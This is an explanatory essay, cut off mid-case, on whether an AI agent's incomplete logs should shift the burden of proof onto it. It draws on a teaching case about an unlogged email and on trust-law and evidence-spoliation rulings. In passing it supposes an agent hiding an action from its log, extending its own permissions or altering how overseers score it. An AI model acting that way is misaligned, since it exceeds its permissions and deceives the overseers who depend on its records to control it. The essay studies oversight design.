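# Shifting the Burden of Proof onto AI Agents That Keep Incomplete Records

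## What does it mean to shift the burden of proof onto an AI agent?

The burden of proof determines who loses on a point when the evidence does not settle it. In most lawsuits the accuser bears this burden, but courts sometimes place it on the other side. Trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit, must in certain cases show that they acted properly or lose on that point. Firms now give comparable responsibilities to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email, changing files and making payments, and these agents' records do not always show what they did. Whether overseers should presume misconduct when the records are incomplete, as courts do with some trustees, is an open question in AI governance.

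In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) constructs a teaching case about a firm whose agent summarises legal documents and emails some of them out. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve the recipient and the file before any attachment leaves the firm. For March, the mail gateway (the server through which all external email passes) lists four emails with attachments from the agent's account to outside addresses, but the agent's own log lists three. Zhao offers three explanations of the fourth email: the agent sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. The server that stores approvals has no approval matching the fourth email. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", meaning that the available records fit both compliance and violation. In a discussion question at the end of the work, Zhao asks who should bear this uncertainty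 and whether silence should "ever count as a violation".

### When the burden matters

Solum (1994) points out in *You Prove It! Why Should I?* that a burden of proof plays no part in the decision once a jury is certain. If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, the firm could see who sent the fourth email and would not need a rule about doubt. Lord Hoffmann explained in *In re B (Children)* (2008), an English child-protection appeal, that a court works with only two values, 0 and 1. A judge therefore may not find that something *might* have happened, and where doubt remains, the burden of proof determines the finding. Baroness Hale added in the same case that judges seldom need this help, because they can generally make up their minds. Overseers of agents may need it more often. Judges can usually compare several witnesses, but Zhao notes that by default only the agent's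 log records each of its actions.

Wexler and Effron (1984), in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, explain the burden of proof with a broken traffic light that is red and green at once. The driver must stop because the green light has the burden of proof and the red light has the benefit of the doubt. Every burden on one side is a benefit to the other. They compare the burden of proof to tossing a weighted coin, and they insist that choosing the weighting is a policy decision, however technical it looks.

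Every rule for overseeing agents therefore contains a burden of proof, even if nobody wrote it down. If the firm leaves the agent's permissions unchanged without ever discussing the fourth email, it has resolved the doubt in the agent's favour. Suspending the agent would resolve it the other way. An auditor can write "undecidable", but the manager still has to decide by Monday whether the agent keeps its mailbox.

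### The legal terms, applied to the fourth email

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties. One, the *burden of production*, is the duty to present evidence on a point. Under the test Méndez gives in *Presumptions and Burden of Proof* (2003), the party must bring enough evidence to avoid losing the point before anyone weighs the two sides. If a client whose document leaked bears this burden, the client must at least produce the gateway's entry. If the firm bears it, the firm must produce some evidence about the fourth email, such as an employee's statement, or lose the point.

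The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker that a claim is true. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. The usual civil standard is the balance of probabilities (American lawyers say "preponderance of the evidence"), which requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is higher still.

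Courts rarely put numbers on the burden or standard of proof, but simple arithmetic shows how the two interact. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the agent sent the fourth email, and let *s* be the standard of proof written as a probability. If the accuser bears the burden, a finding against the agent requires *p* > *s*. If the burden is reversed, the agent's side must prove the opposite to the same standard, so the finding stands unless 1 − *p* > *s*. Moving the burden therefore changes the outcome only when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. On the balance of probabilities, where *s* is 0.5, this happens only in an exact tie. If *s* is 0.9, it happens whenever *p* is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, which covers most contested cases.

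All this assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. Solum distinguishes *risk*, where one can put at least rough probabilities on the possibilities, from *ignorance*, where one cannot. The fourth email may well be a case of ignorance, since the firm may have no idea how often its logging software drops entries or how often staff borrow the agent's account. Under ignorance, the party with the burden loses at any standard of proof, and nobody can claim that placing the burden on one side produces fewer mistakes than placing it on the other. Solum suggests two other reasons for choosing a side, which are the incentive it gives people to preserve evidence in future and fairness between a party who let the evidence disappear and a party who did not.

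A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that the decision-maker must draw from a given fact unless the other side proves otherwise. In Méndez's example, California law presumes that a letter arrived once a party shows that someone addressed and mailed it correctly. Similarly, a presumption for agents could require the overseer to conclude that the agent sent an email once someone shows that the email left the agent's account and that the log has no entry for it.

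"Shifting the burden" can refer to either a weaker or a stronger kind of presumption. The weaker kind shifts only the burden of production. If the firm brings evidence that could support a finding that an employee sent the email, the presumption disappears and the overseer weighs the evidence without it. Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* gives the American federal rule, which makes this kind the default in civil cases. The stronger kind also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the firm must convince the overseer that the agent did not send the email. California has both kinds. According to Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009), the weaker kind exists only to help decide the case at hand, while the stronger kind serves a public policy, such as the security of people who entrust themselves or their property to others. The proposal to treat agents as courts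 treat certain trustees calls for the stronger kind.

An *adverse inference* is milder than either, because the decision-maker is free not to draw it. Solum imagines a son who takes his dead mother's will from the safe, reads it and burns it. The natural inference is that the will favoured his brother. Solum contrasts him with a company that shreds its files every two years and happens to do so days before a rival sues. A court can infer almost nothing from this about what the files contained, so only a presumption could make the shredding count against the company. A firm that deleted the fourth entry after a client complained would resemble the son. A firm whose software silently failed to write the entry is closer to the company, and arguably in a better position, since nobody chose to destroy anything.

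### Disloyalty and carelessness

Presuming that the agent sent the email does not settle what kind of fault to presume. If the approval server's records are complete and show no approval, the agent broke the policy by sending the email. The law of human agents distinguishes two kinds of fault that could explain this. According to NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability*, agents owe their principals (the people they act for) loyalty and care. Loyalty means serving the principal's interests rather than one's own or a third party's, and care means working with reasonable competence and attention. A careless agent might have misread an instruction and then crashed before writing the log entry. A disloyal one might have sent the document to pursue a goal its operator did not share, and kept the entry out of the log for that reason.

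English courts distinguish disloyalty from incompetence. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a case against a solicitor, Lord Justice Millett held that breach of fiduciary duty requires disloyalty and that "Mere incompetence is not enough." A servant who tries to serve the master but does it badly is still faithful. The type of claim also affects what the defendant stands to lose. The Lawyer's *Professional Negligence* (2012) describes mortgage lenders who preferred to accuse their solicitors of breach of trust or fiduciary duty, because the solicitors could not then reduce the damages by citing the lender's own fault, and because causation might be easier to establish.

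For an AI agent too, a presumption of disloyalty is more serious than one of carelessness, and for a reason specific to agents. An operator who concludes that an agent was careless can fix the fault and keep relying on the rest of its work. Disloyalty would put all of that work in doubt, including the log entries for the other three emails, because the agent wrote them. Yet finding four emails but only three log entries doesn't reveal a motive, since a software fault would explain the discrepancy at least as well as a concealed purpose.

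Courts differ on whether a more serious charge needs stronger proof. The Illinois State Bar Association (2007) quotes the state's supreme court as saying that the minimum standard of proof reflects the weight of the interests at stake. The House of Lords said in *In re B* that England has one civil standard however serious the allegation, though courts can use common sense about probabilities to consider how rare a kind of wrongdoing is. Under either approach, an overseer who presumes disloyalty from a gap in the records alone skips a step that courts take seriously.

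### What an agent's log contains

A log is a running list of events that software writes as it works. Zhao's sample log entry for an email contains an identifier that links it to other systems' records, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool it called, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment (a short code that changes if the file does), a reference to the approval, and the time. Another sample entry has a note in place of the approval reference, stating that the user clicked to confirm in the chat window, which does not count as approval under the firm's policy.

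Many logs hold less. Zhao found that a draft internet standard for agents' identity and permissions requires at least seven fields, including the action requested, but not details such as the recipient that determine the action's effect. Neither of the sample entries has a field for the agent's reasons. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) similarly observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step between them. Brandes also separates whether a record is adequate from whether the decision was right. This distinction is useful here because a sound action can leave a poor record.

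The log in the email case was digitally signed, and each entry included a code computed from the one before it. These measures can authenticate the existing entries but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the three entries pass every check and the fourth email remains unexplained.

### Where the rule could operate

The most familiar setting is a lawsuit in which a client sues over the leaked document. The default there is firmly against shifting the burden. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a special education case, the U.S. Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion on the party seeking relief and described decisions that place all of it on the opponent from the outset as extremely rare. A regulator's inquiry is different because the law itself may require records. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events,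 with the first of these duties applying from December 2027. A regulator might treat a gap in the records as a breach of such a duty, but the burden of proof on the agent's conduct shifts only if the regulator presumes from the gap that the agent misbehaved.

An operator can decide whether an agent keeps its permissions without involving a court or regulator. The operator can suspend the agent on slight suspicion and restore it the next day, so a mistaken presumption may do little harm. The remaining setting is training, where a developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model towards higher scores. A scoring rule that marks down every run with a missing entry is a presumption of fault, applied perhaps many thousands of times, and no one contests it unless the developer builds in a way to rebut it.

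"Onto the agent" means different things in these settings. An agent has no assets to pay damages with, and nobody can sue it. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that in most jurisdictions legal liability requires legal personality. In court, then, a burden "on the agent" falls on a person or company behind it. Srinivasan (2026) reports that a California statute in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the other two settings the phrase can be nearly literal, because the agent loses its permissions in one and a low score changes the model in the other. Even there, a person usually has to supply the rebuttal, because the agent's explanation of the fourth email would come from the same source as the incomplete log.

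### Two opposed answers

One answer is that whoever controls the record should bear the burden of proof when the record is incomplete. The firm chose what its agent would log and could have arranged for a second system to monitor it, while the client whose document leaked could do neither. If the client must prove what happened, worse records make the firm less likely to be held liable. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, collect similar arguments from accident law. Presuming negligence can make sense when the injurer holds the evidence or the accident happened within the injurer's sphere of risk, and cheap recording devices such as vehicle black boxes have made the presumption easier to rebut. They also answer the objection that nobody can prove a negative, since a defendant only has to prove that its conduct on the occasion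 in question was careful.

The opposing view is that a missing record is not evidence of wrongdoing. Another email in Zhao's case has no recorded approval because the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao holds that it would be wrong to report a violation, since the approval may have been given, and recommends reporting the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure. Baroness Hale made a related point about people in *In re B*, that a legal threshold protects nobody if suspicion is enough to meet it whenever the accused cannot disprove the suspicion. Guerra and colleagues accept that a presumption of negligence will make some careful people liable, just as the ordinary rule lets some careless people escape liability.

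Supporters of the shift can reply that their rule only determines who bears a loss, not what happened. That reply is strong when the loss is a sum of money or a week's suspension. It is much weaker when the agent is presumed disloyal, because an operator who acts on that finding is acting on a belief about the agent that the gap in its records doesn't support.

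## What happens to a trustee who cannot show what was done?

Trust law has two rules that put the burden of proof on a trustee. The self-dealing rule applies once someone proves that the trustee had a personal interest in a transaction. The records rule applies when the trustee has kept poor accounts, even if nobody alleges a conflict of interest. Trust cases give little support for presuming an AI agent disloyal because its log is incomplete, since that presumption combines the trigger of the records rule with the conclusion of the self-dealing rule.

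### The self-dealing rule

Trustees owe loyalty to the beneficiaries, the people for whom they manage the property. As Judge Zarnoch (2017) explains in *Eric Wesley v. Timothy O'Brien, et al*, a Maryland appeal, trustees may not use the property for their own purposes and must avoid any position where their interests may conflict with their duties. A beneficiary who proves such a conflict does not also have to prove theft, because the conflict is itself forbidden.

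If a trustee buys a beneficiary's share of the trust and the beneficiary proves who the buyer was, the court presumes undue influence, meaning that the trustee exploited the beneficiary's confidence to get the deal. The trusts scholar Charles Rounds writes in *When the centerpiece of a trustee's defense* that the trustee must then prove otherwise. Evidence of a fair price and independent advice would help. Rounds adds that human agents can face the same presumption, citing *Durr v. Volden*, a 2024 North Dakota decision. Someone who holds a general power of attorney and does business with the person who granted it must be able to prove that he gave adequate value and used no undue influence.

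American law is usually stricter when trustees buy the trust's own property. The beneficiary can have the sale cancelled even if the price was fair, unless the trust document, a court or the beneficiary approved it. Careful trustees therefore ask for approval first. In the Nebraska Supreme Court case *In re Rolf H. Brennemann Testamentary Trust* (2014), the trustees had got a county court's permission in 1986 before selling the family ranch to one of themselves. The county court checked that the price was at least the market value.

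### The records rule

Section 83 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* is the usual statement of a trustee's duty to keep records. The Restatement is a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but need not. Rounds reads the section to mean that adequate records are precise, clear, complete and accurate. The official comment connects records to the beneficiaries' other rights, since a beneficiary without records can hardly enforce the duties of prudence and loyalty. TXCPA's *Tell Me More, Tell Me More* (2023), an article for Texas accountants, notes that the duty to keep records is distinct from the duty to inform beneficiaries and may support a separate lawsuit. The records belong to the trust, so the beneficiaries should have reasonable access to them.

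Comment a(1) to section 83, which Zarnoch quotes, lists the consequences of breaking the duty. Trustees must pay for any loss or expense that their poor records cause. A court reviewing their account may resolve doubts against them. It may also cut or refuse their pay, remove them, or charge them for proceedings that better records would have made unnecessary. The comment leaves most of this to the court's discretion. Judges often state the rule about doubts more absolutely, as in Maryland's formula that "all doubts will be resolved against him and not in his favor".

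A court presumes only a little under this rule because of how trust accounts work. Trustees answer for everything the trust received and claim credit for each proper payment they made. In Maryland, a trustee who has not kept proper accounts must prove the right to each credit. If such a trustee claims to have paid a roofer $500 but cannot prove it, the court disallows the credit and the trustee owes the trust $500. The judge does not have to decide where the money went or why. The trustee could rebut the presumption with a receipt, a bank statement, or credible testimony from the roofer.

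The self-dealing rule applies once a conflict of interest is proven. The court then presumes that the trustee abused their position, unless the trustee proves that the deal was fair and freely made. The records rule applies when the trustee kept bad books. In that case the court presumes only that a doubtful item does not count in the trustee's favour, and the trustee can rebut this by proving the item.

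### The order of proof

A trustee with a bad record has to prove only part of the case. Mella (2025) set out the steps for New York in *Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. (Waletzky—Rockefeller)*, a dispute over a Rockefeller family trust. The trustee files an account and a sworn statement supporting it, which is enough if nobody challenges it. A beneficiary who objects must bring evidence that the account is inaccurate or incomplete. If she does, the trustee has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it is accurate and complete. In the terms used for the fourth email, the beneficiary has a burden of production and the trustee a burden of persuasion. But if the beneficiary alleges a breach of fiduciary duty, such as disloyalty or imprudent investment, she has to prove it.

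A court requires further proof before it imposes a *surcharge*, an order that the trustee compensate the trust. Mignogna and DiChello, two American trust lawyers, write in *Addressing Incomplete or Lost Records During Fiduciary Administration* (2024) that there must be proof of a breach of duty and of a related loss. The burden of proof then shifts to the trustee, who can avoid the surcharge by proving that the breach did not cause the loss. The lawyers warn that the details vary between states.

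In Maryland, the beneficiary must first offer some evidence that the trustee neglected a duty. Until then, the trustee has no duty to "prove a negative". *Jacob v. Davis* (1999), reprinted in CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, shows how little evidence can be enough. Under his father's will, a son was due to inherit what remained in two trusts. The estate's official account listed $80,223 as going to one of them, the marital trust, but that trust never received any money. The trustee explained that the estate had turned out to hold no more than $600,000, all of which went to the other trust. The appeal court found this explanation inconsistent with the will, under which the two trusts would have shared any fall in value proportionally.

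The mismatch was enough to require a better explanation from the trustees. But the court refused to hold that anyone had distributed the estate improperly, and it sent the case back for a full account. The fourth email raises a similar problem, since the mail gateway and the agent's log disagree. Under *Jacob v. Davis*, a court can require the party who kept the accounts to explain a disagreement between two records without deciding whether there was misconduct.

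### The Maryland trust that lost two-thirds of its value

The appeal that Zarnoch decided shows how the records rule applies in practice. Eric Wesley became trustee when his father died in April 2009. He and his two sisters were the beneficiaries, and the trust was then worth $1,951,368. One sister went to court, and in June 2014 a judge removed Wesley and appointed a lawyer, Timothy O'Brien, in his place. By August 2014 the trust was worth $615,715.

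Wesley filed an account of his five years in charge, a set of spreadsheets that his lawyer's brother, a licensed tax preparer, made largely from what Wesley told him. O'Brien asked for receipts and learned that there were none. Wesley testified that he was "very bad about that" and was an "electronic guy" who lost paper. O'Brien then listed every item he could not explain or thought the trust was owed.

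| Item | Amount | Basis for charging it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Wesley, to "cash" or to an illegible payee | $248,650.00 | No receipts |
| Payments to recipients O'Brien could not identify | $361,677.10 | No receipts |
| Cheques to Wes Tex, a property company that Wesley and his father had owned | $87,500.00 | Trust money sent to Wesley's company |
| Trust's 60% share of a Wes Tex bank account | $133,846.91 | Missing from Wesley's account |
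| Trust's 60% share of a Wes Tex land sale | $229,492.51 | Money due to the trust |
| Father's tax refund, deposited with Wes Tex | $63,613.00 | Missing from Wesley's account |
| Interest on the trust's loan to Wes Tex | $25,153.71 | Money due to the trust |
| **Total** | **$1,149,933.23** | |
| Credits to Wesley | −$392,863.19 | |
| **Wesley's liability** | **$757,070.04** | |

The two items that depended on missing receipts come to $610,327, a little over half of the total. Nearly all the rest involved Wes Tex. O'Brien knew where that money had gone, and the problem was that it went to a company in which Wesley had a personal stake. Only the $361,677 item depended entirely on not knowing who had received the money, because some of the other item, $248,650, went to Wesley himself.

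On appeal, Wesley argued that O'Brien had proved neither misconduct nor any link between the poor records and the losses. O'Brien had admitted in testimony that the undocumented payments could have been valid. Zarnoch replied that a mere possibility could not meet Wesley's burden of proof. The trial judge was also free to distrust an account that Wesley had reconstructed from memory. The appeal court upheld the full $757,070 in April 2017 and ordered Wesley to pay the costs. The opinion is unreported, so lawyers cannot cite it as authority in Maryland, but the rules it applies come from older reported cases.

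The judges stopped well short of presuming the worst about Wesley. The trust had lost $1,335,653, but nobody asked him to repay all of it merely because he had been in charge. O'Brien even credited him with $38,450 in deposits from unknown sources.

An agent's own explanation of a missing log entry has the same weakness as Wesley's spreadsheets, since both come from the party whose conduct is in question. The explanation is still evidence, and the judge heard Wesley's testimony before rejecting it.

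### Where the records rule stops

The trustees in the Nebraska case lost almost every legal argument about records but did not have to compensate anyone. They had sold the ranch for $494,021, mostly in instalments, to John Brennemann, a trustee and grandson of the man who set up the trust. Another grandchild, Kim Abbott, later sued. The trustees had no documents from before 2002, which they said banks and accountants had destroyed. Abbott wanted them to pay whatever they could not account for, including $307,943 of principal and interest from the sale. The Nebraska Supreme Court agreed that trustees are normally presumed to have acted properly, but that these trustees had lost that presumption once their failure to keep records became clear, so doubts were resolved against them.

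Other evidence then removed the doubts. In 2006 a bank had released its claim on the ranch, and Abbott's own expert admitted that a commercial bank would not do so without proof of every payment. The trust's share of the instalment principal was $141,692, close to the $139,795 cost of an investment fund that the trustees later held. The court concluded that the money had arrived and the trustees had managed it properly, so their breach was harmless. But it sent the question of Abbott's legal fees back to the county court, because it had taken litigation to settle doubts that proper records would have prevented.

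The bank's release served as evidence, as an independent record would for an agent. The bank was owed part of the money, so it had good reason not to sign early. If overseers presumed against an agent before looking for evidence of this kind, that would be harsher than the rule for trustees.

Good faith cannot take the place of such evidence. In *Richards v. Barry* (1968), a Wisconsin trial judge had approved $7,463.11 in farm expenses because the trustee was honest and the farm had not lost money. Chief Justice Hallows rejected both reasons. A trustee handles other people's money and must be able to account for it whether the trust does well or badly. The trustee had proved other payments from secondary evidence, but Hallows thought that inferring the doubtful payments from the proven ones was the same good-faith argument. The court disallowed the $7,463.11 and denied the trustee any pay,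 which the trial judge had set at $5,560.85.

The Rockefeller decision limits the rule in another way, by addressing what a trustee has to record. In 1943 John D. Rockefeller Jr. set up a trust for his granddaughter, Lucy Waletzky, with a bank that later became part of JPMorgan. By 1962 about 95% of the trust was in two oil stocks. The bank began selling them in April 1967 and sold more than 70% within 15 months. Waletzky said keeping them would have brought her another $58 million. She objected that the bank had no record of *why* it sold, and asked the court to draw adverse inferences.

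The bank had records of the trades, and stamped diary entries showing that a committee reviewed the trust at least once a year through 1968. An expert witness testified that banks did not customarily write down the "whys" and "wherefores" of investment decisions. Mella accepted this and found that the bank had no duty to create the documents Waletzky wanted. She also found that the errors Waletzky had identified, such as a sale dated January in one record and February in another, were too small to matter. Mella dismissed all of Waletzky's objections in July 2025 and drew no adverse inference.

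By this reasoning, an agent's log with no field for reasons would not count as deficient if comparable logs have none either. That is fair to a single operator, but in a young industry where every operator records very little, a standard based on custom would make all their records adequate. Trust lawyers are divided about how important it is to record reasons. Mignogna and DiChello consider records of a trustee's rationale as important as records of transactions, and a treatise that Rounds quotes calls it "crucial" for corporate trustees to keep details such as the minutes of their investment committees.

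The document that creates a trust can also move the burden back to whoever sues the trustee. In Texas, a woman's will left property in trust for her son, Kelley Joste, and allowed him to be his own trustee. The will had an *exculpatory clause*, which excused trustees from liability for anything done in good faith and without gross negligence. Joste died leaving few records, and his estranged daughter died soon afterwards. Her executor sued Joste's executor, alleging among other things that Joste had given himself too much from the trust and documented nothing. Once Joste's executor had produced the clause, the daughter's executor needed evidence of bad faith or gross negligence. In *Kohlhausen v. Baxendale* (2018), which the law firm Winstead quotes at length, the Texas Court of Appeals held that scant records were not evidence of either, and affirmed the judgment that Joste's side had won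 without a trial.

Rounds, in *All doubts are resolved against the trustee*, treats the case as a Texas exception to the general rule. That probably overstates the change, since TXCPA still lists record-keeping among a Texas trustee's duties and the result depended heavily on the clause. The result also fits poorly with *Raak v. Raak*, a Michigan case in the CALI chapter. About $70,000 was missing in that case, and the court ordered the trustees to account even though the trust document said they "need keep no accounts". Mignogna and DiChello consider it unsettled whether a trustee who breaks the duty to keep records can still rely on an exculpatory clause.

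An operator's terms of service could contain a similar clause, perhaps excusing the operator unless the customer proves gross negligence. After *Kohlhausen*, a legal presumption against incomplete records might do little to help a customer who had agreed to such terms.

### Do missing records ever prove disloyalty?

None of these courts presumed disloyalty from missing records alone. *Richards v. Barry* is the clearest example, because the trial judge had found the trustee honest and the higher court still charged him. Hallows explained that the court refused his pay because he had not done the work with ordinary skill and care, and so had not earned it, not as a penalty for a breach of trust. Because he had not acted in bad faith, the court charged the beneficiaries' $12,197 in legal and accounting fees to the estate rather than to him personally.

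New York reaches a similar result through the order of proof. A trustee with incomplete records may have to prove the account, but whoever alleges disloyalty must still prove it. Waletzky claimed that the bank had bought shares in airlines and other companies to gain influence over them. Mella called this speculation, because no evidence showed that the trust department knew about the bank's commercial dealings with those companies.

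Wesley's case comes closest to combining the two rules. The trial judge found that he had failed to administer the trust "in the interest of the beneficiaries", which sounds like a finding of disloyalty. On appeal, Zarnoch wrote that several payments raised questions of self-dealing, which helped shift the burden of proof to Wesley. But those questions came from surviving evidence that money had gone to Wesley or his company. Where O'Brien could not tell who had been paid, Wesley owed the money because he could not justify a credit for it.

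The older language is broader than the penalties that followed. Hallows wrote that "all presumptions are against" a trustee whose accounts are unclear, but the trustee in that case lost $7,463.11 in credits and the trustee's pay, and was not presumed dishonest. A court can also remove a trustee for poor records, as the Maryland judge removed Wesley. Removal protects the beneficiaries whether the trustee was dishonest or just bad at keeping records. Suspending an agent's access to email could work in the same way, because the overseer could justify it by the poor records without claiming to know the agent's motives.

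### Which of the courts' reasons apply to an AI agent?

One reason for the records rule is that trustees control the evidence. In a Nebraska case, Abbott argued that she could not prove what had happened to the money because only the trustees held the records. The *Raak* court quoted a treatise on the more general point that beneficiaries without an account cannot know whether anyone has wronged them. The same reasoning applies well to a client whose document has leaked and who cannot see the firm's logs.

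The comparison with a trustee applies less well inside the firm. A trustee makes the payments, keeps the books and pays any surcharge. With an AI agent these roles are split: the model acts, the operator largely decides what the software records, and a person or company pays any money owed. Control of the evidence is therefore mainly a reason to put the burden of proof on the operator. It counts against the agent only to the extent that the agent writes its own log and could have left something out.

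The self-dealing rule exists because a trustee on both sides of a deal may be tempted to favour himself, and the beneficiary will rarely be able to prove that he did. An AI agent has no bank account, so overseers would need another way to identify a conflict of interest. They could look for actions that would extend the agent's own permissions, change how its overseers score it, or alter its log. Proof that an agent had taken such an action without authority would resemble proof that a trustee had bought trust property himself, and would give some basis for presuming disloyalty. Emailing a legal summary to an outside address reveals no comparable interest. An agent that steers purchases towards its developer's other products reveals a more ordinary conflict of interest, but the interest is the developer's.

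Courts also want to discourage people from destroying records. In *Matter of Sanchez*, Anderson (2017) considered a 1927 trust for which the bank had almost no papers left. The bank argued that it would never have destroyed the records without first accounting to the woman who created the trust. Anderson called this "specious" and ordered the bank to account. The judge reasoned that trustees could otherwise protect themselves from inquiry by disposing of their records, deliberately or through negligence.

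This applies fully to operators, since they decide how long to keep logs and how much to spend on storing them. It applies to a model only if training makes the model respond to the rule. It is also weaker for losses that nobody could have prevented. Mignogna and DiChello observe that a trustee who lost papers in a hurricane, fire or flood tends to get more sympathy than a negligent one. The approval log in Zhao's case disappeared during a planned storage migration, so a court might well be unsympathetic.

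The bank in *Sanchez* also relied on *Matter of Reckford* (1954), in which New York's highest court had relaxed the rule for a family trustee. A father had managed property that passed to his son, who worked with him and trusted him. After both died, an outsider to their arrangement wanted an account. The court required the outsider to show first that the father had not already accounted to his son. Anderson refused to extend this requirement to the bank, a professional trustee that had existed continuously, through its predecessors, since the trust began. An operator that has replaced one model with another is in much the same position as the bank, because the organisation that ran the old model and should have kept the log still exists, even if the model that sent the email is gone.

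The remedy is the hardest part to carry over to AI agents, because an unexplained $500 payment has an obvious dollar value and an unexplained email does not. The nearest equivalent to disallowing a credit would be to treat the fourth email as unapproved until someone proves otherwise, and perhaps to withdraw the agent's permission to send attachments in the meantime. That would follow the trust courts in dealing with one item at a time. In *Richards v. Barry*, the court did not accept the $7,463.11 that the trustee could not prove just because he had proved other payments, and it did not strike out the proved payments because of the missing amount. On the same approach, the fourth email would be no reason to disbelieve the log's entries for the other three, which match the gateway's.

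## When do other areas of law hold a missing record against its keeper?

Outside trust law, courts vary widely in how they treat people who failed to keep a record they should have kept. US federal courts require proof that electronic data was lost deliberately before they presume anything about it. A US employer without proper time records may have to pay wages based on an estimate of the hours worked, even if the gap was an honest mistake. German courts presume that a doctor skipped a required step if the patient's file does not mention it. Florida courts go further and can presume that surgeons operated carelessly if the hospital negligently failed to keep notes of the operation.

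### Lost electronic data in American federal courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its current form since 1 December 2015, covers electronic information that a party to a lawsuit has lost. As Grimm (2015) points out, the rule creates no duty to preserve anything. It relies on a duty that judges had already developed, which begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A firm that loses an agent's log before anyone has complained will therefore usually face no consequences under this rule. Under the drafters' official commentary, presented in Campbell's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2014), even a separate legal duty to keep the log would not necessarily create a duty to preserve it for the lawsuit.

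A court can act only if the party should have preserved the information for the lawsuit, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. Information can be lost despite reasonable steps, and the commentary gives a flooded computer room and a failed cloud service as examples. A court may still ask whether the party knew of such risks and guarded against them.

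If the conditions hold, the rule allows two levels of response. If the court finds that the loss has prejudiced the other side, it may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss, or excluding a document that the lost data might have contradicted. The court must find that the party that lost the data acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information before it may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against that party.

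Some federal courts used to be stricter about carelessness. FindLaw's *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* reproduces the best-known decision, from 2002. In a contract dispute, Residential Funding said it could not retrieve emails from October to December 1998, the critical period, from its backup tapes. It handed over the tapes days before the trial, and the other side's contractor found 950,000 emails on them within four days. The trial judge refused to tell the jury to presume that the missing emails would have hurt Residential Funding, and the jury awarded the company $96.4 million.

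The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the judge had applied the wrong test, because ordinary negligence can be enough for an adverse inference. Each party should bear the risk of its own negligence, and the side that needed the evidence is no better off if its opponent lost it by accident rather than on purpose. This is the most direct legal support for holding a gap in an agent's log against a careless operator. But the facts also show its weakness, since only thirty of the 4,000 emails the contractor printed were relevant, and none of those thirty seemed to damage Residential Funding.

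The drafters of the new rule rejected this approach. In its report, the Rules Committee described companies that spent millions of dollars preserving data for lawsuits that nobody might ever file, because they feared that a court would later call some loss negligent. It gave four objections to drawing an adverse inference from negligence:

- A careless party may lose helpful data as easily as harmful data, so the inference could tip the case in a way the data never would have.
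- People lose electronic data more easily than physical objects, so the penalty would fall often, and on unsophisticated parties.
- The threat of an inference encourages people to keep far too much, at great cost.
- Electronic data often exists in several places, so losing one copy tends to do less harm.

The first objection applies fully to agents. If a storage fault deletes records of good and bad conduct at the same rate, the loss isn't evidence of either. The last objection is weaker for agents than for office email, because by default an agent's log may be the only record of some of its actions. The over-preservation argument is also weaker, because people who oversee agents may want operators to keep more records than they do now, although storage still costs money.

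The Second Circuit has since accepted the change. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), Richard Hoffer sued police officers over his arrest in Yonkers, New York. An officer testified that he had used his taser on Hoffer twice. The taser's automatic log listed a test at the start of the shift and only one later use, and the officer said the video of the first use had "somehow" been overwritten. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had overheard another officer, holding a USB drive, say that it showed everything the police did and nothing Hoffer did.

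The trial judge refused an adverse inference instruction because it was not clear that the first video had ever existed, and the officers had not tried to hide that there were two uses. Hoffer's lawyer could still mention the missing video in her closing argument. The appeals court agreed, and held that a party who wants the severe sanctions must prove intent on the balance of probabilities. Some trial judges had required stronger proof. In an earlier case on FindLaw, about a deleted email account, the judge ordered measures to cure the prejudice but found no "clear and convincing evidence" of intent.

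*Hoffer* kept the negligence standard for evidence that is not electronic. In New York's federal courts, a firm that carelessly loses an approval may therefore face an adverse inference if the approval was on a paper form, but not if it was stored on a server. Agents' logs are electronic, so the more lenient standard applies to them.

In *Core Labs. LP v. Spectrum Tracer Servs., LLC* (2016), a federal court in Oklahoma found an adverse inference appropriate after the defendant lost emails while changing service providers, even though it had tried to preserve them. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the official commentary, which exempts losses that happen despite reasonable steps.

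FindLaw's *United States ex rel. Melissa Staggers and Rhonda Kurdelmeyer v. Medtronic, Inc* reproduces a later and more detailed decision. Two former sales representatives alleged that Medtronic, a medical device maker, had caused doctors to submit false claims to Medicare. In 2015, Medtronic began moving more than a billion emails to a new archive. It had a procedure for going back to the old archive to copy the emails of employees on *legal hold*, whose records it had to preserve for a lawsuit. But the procedure missed some employees whose network accounts the company had deleted after they left. Medtronic removed the old archive in February 2021, and everything it had not copied was lost. Later searches showed that emails were missing for twenty employees relevant to the case.

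The judge gave no remedy for losses caused by the migration itself, which she or he attributed to "a confluence of unusual circumstances".

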